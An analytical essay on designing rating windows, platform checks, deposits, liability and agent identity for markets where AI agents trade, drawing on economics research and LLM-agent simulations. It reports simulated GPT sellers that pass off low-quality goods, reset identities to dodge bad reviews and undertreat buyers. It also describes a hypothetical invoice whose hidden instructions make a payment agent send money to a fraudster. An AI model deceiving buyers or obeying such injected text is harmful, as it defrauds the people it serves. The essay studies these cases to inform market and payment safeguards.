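Permanent records can shut down a market where sellers' quality changes, even though such records seem safest for buyers. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers whose quality is redrawn at random times. For an AI agent, this could happen when its operator replaces the underlying model. Suppose good work is worth $100 to buyers, bad work is worth nothing, and either costs the seller $60. Each new draw has a 50% chance of making the seller good. The average seller's work is therefore worth $50, which is less than it costs, so nobody will buy from a seller without evidence that it is better than average.

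With permanent records, every seller eventually turns bad, sells once more and gets a bad rating. It may become good again, but buyers who see the old rating will never think the chance of that is above 50%. They will therefore never pay $60, so the seller cannot make the sale that would prove it has improved. In the long run all trade stops, even if buyers knew every seller's quality at the start.

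Deleting bad ratings after a fixed period solves this, provided the period is long enough. Sellers without a visible bad rating are then better than average, because most of the bad ones are still serving out their exclusion. Suppose each seller gets about ten chances to sell a year, its quality is redrawn once a year on average, and the platform displays no good ratings. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas then give these results:

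- If bad ratings disappear in less than 19 days, too many bad sellers return and buyers refuse to pay $60.
- The total gain from trade is highest when they disappear after about nine months. About 86% of the sellers that can trade are then good, and about half of all sellers are excluded at any time.
- If quality changes twice as often, the best period is about six months.

When the average seller isn't worth buying from, good ratings should disappear sooner than bad ones. Displaying good ratings for long makes sellers without them look worse by comparison, so buyers stop trying those sellers. In 2008, eBay limited its main reputation score to the last year of feedback, good and bad alike. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo think it should at least have considered a different window for each. Removing good ratings sooner would also leave exploiters with less reputation to abuse, though honest sellers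 would have less to show for years of good work. A market where the average seller is worth buying from doesn't need this treatment to survive.

In the main version of the model, sellers cannot choose their quality, so forgiveness does not tempt anyone to cheat. An extension in which they can invest in quality gives similar results if the investment is cheap enough. But *Variable temptations and black mark reputations* (2014), which studies people who sometimes face a strong temptation to betray a partner and get a black mark when they do, found that forgetting some black marks at random did not improve outcomes. The case for forgiving an AI seller is therefore strongest when there is reason to think the seller has changed, for example because it runs on a new model, and weakest when the same agent merely had a tempting opportunity. Since an operator could announce a trivial update to clear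 its record, the platform would need evidence that the agent now behaves differently.

*Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) shows that temporary exclusion can fail if buyers know when it will end. Suppose a bad deal stays on a seller's record for ten rounds. With one round left, the seller has almost as much to lose by cheating as a seller with a clean record, so a buyer can profitably trust it. Exclusion then ends a round early, so the same reasoning applies to a seller with two rounds left, and so on until exclusion no longer deters anyone.

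Hiding the date of the bad deal prevents this. A seller with nine rounds of exclusion left adds only one more by cheating again, so it is still dangerous. Buyers that cannot tell it from a seller with one round left will avoid both. This conflicts with the earlier reason for showing dates, which was to let buyers avoid a seller that cheats at regular intervals. A platform can get both benefits by removing a seller from its listings for the full period and showing dates only after it returns.

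The platform, not the seller, should control when records of deals are deleted. A fixed schedule makes a seller wait out its punishment. Pei found that sellers gain almost nothing from building a reputation if they can easily erase the records of their own bad deals. But no rating window will deter a seller that has decided to leave from cheating on its last sale, so the platform would need to hold a deposit that the seller could lose for cheating.

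## Verification, deposits and liability

A check before payment can deter even a seller that plans to leave after its next sale, because the seller gets nothing if the check finds fraud. But buyers stop checking when fraud is rare, and fraud can then return. A platform can prevent this by checking a fixed share of deals itself, however little fraud it finds.

### Checks that continue when fraud is rare

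In the checking game, sellers are honest if they expect checks on more than a third of deals. Suppose the platform checks a random 40% of deals and buyers check none. Cheating earns 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 on average, less than the 4 from an honest deal, so the share of cheats shrinks whether it starts at 1% or 50%. The swings end because the amount of checking no longer depends on the amount of fraud.

Buyers also save money. Without the platform's checks, each deal at equilibrium costs a buyer 1 on average, whether the buyer pays for a check or takes a 10% chance of losing 10. Having the platform check 40% of deals costs 0.4 per deal. Fines become useful too, although they left fraud unchanged when buyers decided how much to check. With a fine of 6, the platform can deter sellers from fraud by checking 20% of deals, at a cost of 0.2 per deal.

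If the fee for these checks were voluntary, a buyer that refused to pay would still benefit, because sellers can't tell which deals the platform will check. The platform therefore has to charge for every deal, most simply through its commission. It also has to check large orders more often. A seller that could earn 12 by cheating on a large order, instead of 6, would be honest only if the platform checked more than two thirds of such orders.

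Like the buyers, the platform will be tempted to cut back on checks because its inspectors find almost nothing. It also earns commission on fraudulent deals. Suppose it lowers the inspection rate from 40% to 30%, which immediately saves a quarter of the cost. Cheating now earns 4.2, slightly more than honesty. If the market's cycle would take a year without the platform's checks, the share of cheats would take about four years to rise from 0.1% to 10%. After two years it would still be only about 1%, so the cut would appear to have worked.

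A promise to keep checking is therefore worth little unless outsiders can verify it. The platform could choose which deals to check by public lottery, or give an outside inspector a long contract that pays for each check rather than for each fraud found. It could also plant a few false listings so that inspectors always have something to find. If they started missing more of these, the platform would know they had become careless.

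### Why deposits can avoid the cycle

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests deposits in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality product costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the prices, and buyers learn the true quality only after they buy.

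An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller $4. Passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns $6. In one version of the market, a seller can back its claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer that receives a worse product than promised can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and gets the $8 if the challenge succeeds. If buyers challenge a share *p* of such lies, lying earns less than honesty when

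$$6 - 8p < 4,$$

which means when *p* is above one quarter.

In the checking game, a buyer pays for a check before it knows whether the seller has cheated, so most checks are wasted when fraud is rare. A buyer protected by a deposit can wait until it has the product before deciding whether to challenge the seller. It spends nothing if the product is good and gains $7 by challenging if the product is bad, whether 1% or 50% of sellers lie. A long period without fraud therefore does not weaken buyers' reason to challenge.

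This argument assumes that buyers notice bad quality at no cost. If a buyer must spend $0.70 to test a delivered product, testing pays only when more than 10% of the claims backed by deposits are false, and the cycle can return. A larger deposit then helps, unlike a larger fine in the checking game, because the buyer receives the money. With a $15 deposit, the buyer gains $14 from a successful challenge, so testing pays when more than 5% of claims are false.

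Larger deposits also encourage false accusations. A buyer can profit by challenging honest sales if the judge wrongly sides with the buyer more than one time in eight. With a $15 deposit, one error in 15 is enough. The simulated market avoids this problem because its judgements are always correct.

A dishonest seller can also choose not to offer a deposit. In theory, buyers prevent this by refusing to buy any product advertised as high quality without one. Honest sellers then offer deposits, which they expect to get back, and liars cannot afford to imitate them. But in the simulation, buyers could spend $600 a round, while sellers in the market with deposits offered products priced at about $330 a round in total. Buyers bought everything, so a seller still earned $6 from a lie without a deposit.

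### How the simulated sellers behaved

The researchers compared a market that had only ratings with one that had ratings and optional deposits. The table shows averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| High-quality products sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
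| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from 13% of all sales to 3%. The total gain to both sides rose mainly because sellers made better products. A high-quality product creates $8 of value, while a low-quality one creates $2, whether or not the seller lies about it.

The reported profits imply that no seller lost a deposit. The 14.0 false sales earned $84, or exactly $6 each, which is the profit from a lie that no buyer successfully challenges. Either these listings had no deposits or buyers failed to challenge them. Sellers became more honest when deposits were available, but the experiment doesn't show that buyers would challenge enough lies to make lying unprofitable. These sellers could have earned more by lying without a deposit, and more capable sellers might notice that.

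In the market with only ratings, the researchers also asked every seller about its plans in each round. Each question offered two answers, and many sellers chose the exploitative one:

- All of them would sell low quality if this were the last round and the platform were about to delete their reputations.
- 63% would reset their identity to escape bad reviews.
- 43% would sell low quality at the start, while buyers could not see their history.
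- 23% would cut prices to build a reputation quickly.
- 16% would cheat while ratings were delayed.

Some of these answers were responses to leading questions. In the question about resets, every seller was told that it had many bad reviews because of its own past fraud, whether or not this was true. An honest newcomer might also cut prices to gain a reputation. Still, sellers did reset their identities an average of 10.6 times per run. But they lied much less often than would have been profitable. Since every product sold at a fixed price, bad ratings did not reduce sellers' profits, and a seller interested only in profit would have lied about every product from the first round.

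The researchers then opened a channel where sellers could talk to each other, and posted bad news in it. After news of higher platform fees, false sales averaged 7.4 with only ratings and zero with deposits. After news of an urgent debt, the averages were 9.6 and 1.0. But after news of a price war, they were 9.8 and 8.0, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

The news of a price war did not change any prices or costs in the simulation, although the researchers suggest that a price war weakens deposits by reducing the profit from honest sales. If the deposit stayed at $8, even a real price war would not change the share of lies that buyers have to challenge, because a price cut reduces the profit from an honest product and a false one equally. If the deposit fell to $6 along with the price, that share would rise from a quarter to a third.

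Lying was rare in all three markets that had bad news and only ratings, whereas the main comparison had 45.8 false sales. The sellers' conversations or the news itself may have reduced lying more than deposits did, so the main result could depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o, now an old model, played every role, and each condition had only five runs. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with human buyers and language-model sellers, also found less cheating with deposits. That makes it more believable that deposits reduce cheating, but doesn't confirm the size of the effect.

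### Work that buyers cannot judge

If buyers can prove fewer lies, the deposit has to be larger. When cheating saves the seller an amount *s* and buyers prove a share *p* of lies, the deposit has to exceed *s*/*p*. For a job on which cheating saves $50, this gives:

| Share of lies that buyers prove | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $50 |
| 25% | More than $200 |
| 5% | More than $1,000 |

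Few small sellers could afford to tie up $1,000 for every job. If one honest job in 50 led to a wrong judgement, the deposit would also cost honest sellers an average of $20 a job. For some credence goods, buyers can prove almost nothing, and no realistic deposit would be large enough.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a market of four buyers and four sellers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer had either a small or a serious problem and chose among the sellers, but only the sellers could tell how serious a problem was. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both kinds. A solution was worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market earned $1.60. Buyers noticed if a serious problem remained, but if their problem was solved, they couldn't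 tell whether they had paid for more treatment than they needed.

When the agents met only once and sellers could do as they liked, buyers never hired a seller unless the prompt told sellers to maximise both sides' combined payoff. Under liability, a rule that sellers must solve the buyer's problem, every buyer entered the market. Most sellers whose prompts did not tell them to care about buyers still charged the high price for cheap treatments. The overcharging moved money from buyers to sellers, but every buyer's problem was still solved.

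Liability worked because the simulation gave sellers no way to break the rule. In a real market, someone would have to show afterwards that the seller had not solved the problem. Erlei and Meub point out that proving fraud or negligence is often impossible. Liability is therefore probably better suited to code that must pass a test than to a sales analysis.

The researchers also ran markets of 16 rounds without liability. In some, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or see which treatment they had received. The table shows how often sellers chose the cheap treatment for a serious problem, with results from an earlier experiment with human participants for comparison.

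| Sellers | No added information | Buyers recognise sellers | Buyers see the treatment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

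Both kinds of information made people more honest but had little effect on most of the AI sellers. One reason is that AI buyers mainly looked at prices. In the one-off markets where buyers could see the treatment, sellers with no stated goal charged an average of about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one. After costs, they earned $2 from the cheap treatment and $1 from the expensive one, so they had a reason to undertreat serious problems. Every buyer still hired one of these sellers.

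Buyers also failed to use what they learned about individual sellers. When sellers maximised their own payoffs, being able to recognise them reduced the four buyers' total gain over 16 rounds from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they could have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised the buyers' total gain from $103 to $184. Recognising sellers therefore does not reliably protect buyers like these.

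Fraud did not cycle in these markets. It stayed near 100% when sellers had no instruction to care about buyers, because competition lowered prices and buyers kept returning. In the models where agents can refuse to trade, exploitation falls because victims leave, but these buyers stayed even when they lost money.

Telling sellers to be fair or to maximise the combined payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, but operators would have to be willing to use such sellers. The four sellers that maximised the combined payoff lost about $60 in total over 16 rounds. Fair sellers earned more than selfish ones where buyers could see the treatment. But all the sellers in each market had the same prompt, and buyers preferred low prices, so a cheaper dishonest seller might have taken the fair sellers' customers.

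### Guarantees and careless buyers

A platform can also promise to refund cheated buyers. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues found in *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) that after eBay added such protection, sellers provided better quality and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. Buyers also paid a smaller premium to sellers with eBay's badge for good reputation, presumably because reputation mattered less once buyers could get their money back. Hui and colleagues estimated that total welfare rose by 2.9%.

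At Eachnet, however, Cai and colleagues found that stronger protection led to worse evaluations of sellers, which fits their model, in which protected buyers trust too readily. The checking game suggests that the effect depends largely on who pays for the refund. If the platform refunds half of buyers' losses, fraud doubles at equilibrium, because sellers keep what they gain by cheating.

If sellers pay half of each cheated buyer's loss of 10, cheating a buyer that trusts them earns 6 − 5 = 1 instead of 6. They earn 4 by being honest, which is better even if no buyer checks. In general, sellers are honest without any checks if they have to fully refund more than a fifth of the buyers they cheat. Careless buyers then do little harm, provided they still notice and report bad work.

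A seller that has already closed its account may never pay compensation. The platform could cover such losses from a common fund, but honest sellers would then pay for the cheats that escape. Holding each payment until the complaint period ends would protect the money from that sale, though it would delay honest sellers' income. Deposits could cover losses larger than the payment.

### When a fraudster deceives an agent

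Payment rules have to specify who bears the loss when a fraudster tricks a buyer's agent into sending money to the wrong account. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The owner never approved this payment but had authorised the agent to pay invoices.

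In Britain, two sets of rules could cover the loss, and neither clearly does:

- A bank must refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. But customers can consent in advance, so the bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by delegating it.
- Since October 2024, small businesses and consumers have had a right to refunds when a fraudster deceives them into authorising a payment. In this case, the fraudster deceived only the software, and the rules do not specify whether that counts.

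RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from authority to choose whom to pay. This distinction could help divide the loss. A bank might refund any payment to an unapproved account if the owner had limited the agent to approved ones. An owner who gave the agent more freedom could bear part of the loss. Operators would have little reason to limit their agents if banks always refunded the owner, but a policy of no refunds could ruin small businesses that had taken sensible precautions.

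A merchant that can't prove a cardholder authorised an agent's purchase may have to return the money, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Without an accepted form of proof, merchants are likely to block such purchases with existing fraud controls. Honest agents would then lose access to sellers because nobody had settled who is responsible when an agent is dishonest or mistaken.

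The agent may also buy the wrong thing without any fraud. Mike Lozanoff, head of merchant services at the bank JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that it was unclear who would have to correct such a mistake. In April 2026, American Express promised to cover the cost when agents go wrong, according to Kubinec's *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026). A payment company that bears these losses has a reason to screen agents and merchants, but its customers have less reason to supervise their own agents.

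Banks want common standards for AI shopping agents. In September 2026, a group including NatWest and Bank of America set out principles for developing these agents and warned of more scams, fraud and data breaches (Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks said agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026). They have a direct interest in common standards, since unclear liability could leave them paying refunds. Other payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology (Pizzolato, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, 2026).

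### What verified identity adds

Refunds and fines can deter a seller only if someone can find it and collect the money. Verified identity links an agent to a person or firm that remains responsible after the agent's account closes. It also makes it harder for an operator to start over under a new identity, because the platform can recognise who is behind the new account.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a lasting identifier that works across platforms, along with digitally signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 jobs, and the seller could show it to a buyer elsewhere. The buyer can verify that the marketplace issued the statement and that nobody has altered it, but still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

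A valid signature does not show that the 500 jobs were good, or even genuine. A seller that stores its own credentials can show buyers the favourable ones and withhold the rest. Buyers would need access to an issuer's complete record, or at least to a count of failures that the seller can't hide.

A lasting identifier also doesn't prevent an operator from creating another one. One type that Tomašev and colleagues describe is meant for temporary agents and needs no registration. For schemes that need to limit each person to one share, they suggest proof that each account belongs to a different person. Some systems establish this through a network of people who vouch for each other, while another scans the user's iris.

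Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard have released products to manage the risks of agents and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, the industry is still moving faster to accept agents' payments than to verify their identities.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

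If an agent uses the same identifier in every market, anyone who collects the records could learn its operator's suppliers, prices and plans. The retailer's competitors might work out what it was about to sell from the analyses its agent bought. Using a separate pseudonym in each market would limit this, and a verifier could identify the operator only after fraud was proven. But a seller with a bad record in one market could then enter another where buyers couldn't see that record.

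In the strictest proposal, which Tomašev and colleagues mention, governments might make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents, so that regulators could expel agents that break the rules. This would also exclude the most people. A large company could easily register, but a student with a useful agent or an operator without accepted identity documents might not be able to. A less restrictive rule would require verification only above a certain value and let unverified agents take small jobs with payment held in escrow. The limit would have to apply to an operator's total sales, or a cheat could split one large fraud among many small accounts.

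Deposits favour sellers with money. In TruthMarketTwin, each seller has $18 a round for production, enough to make four high-quality products. If the $8 deposit on each product had to come from the same $18, a seller could make and cover only one. An insurer could put up the deposit for a small fee, but it would have to judge how likely the seller was to cheat, and newcomers would probably pay the most.

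If a few companies verified agents for many markets, they would have considerable power over those agents. One mistaken decision could cut an honest agent off from all of those markets, so the agent's operator would need a quick way to appeal. A verifier might also refuse agents that compete with its own. If it held sellers' deposits as well, it could disappear with them, as some darknet market operators have done with buyers' payments. Separate companies should therefore verify agents, hold deposits and judge disputes.

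A shared verifier could also create larger waves of fraud than separate ones. If it reduced its checks after several years with little fraud, every market that relied on it would become vulnerable at once. Competition between verifiers would make this less likely, but dishonest sellers would look for the least strict one. Making verifiers pay part of the loss when they approve a cheat would give them a reason to stay strict when fraud is rare. It would also make them more reluctant to approve honest newcomers, so their share of the loss would have to be small enough that approving a seller without a record was still worthwhile.
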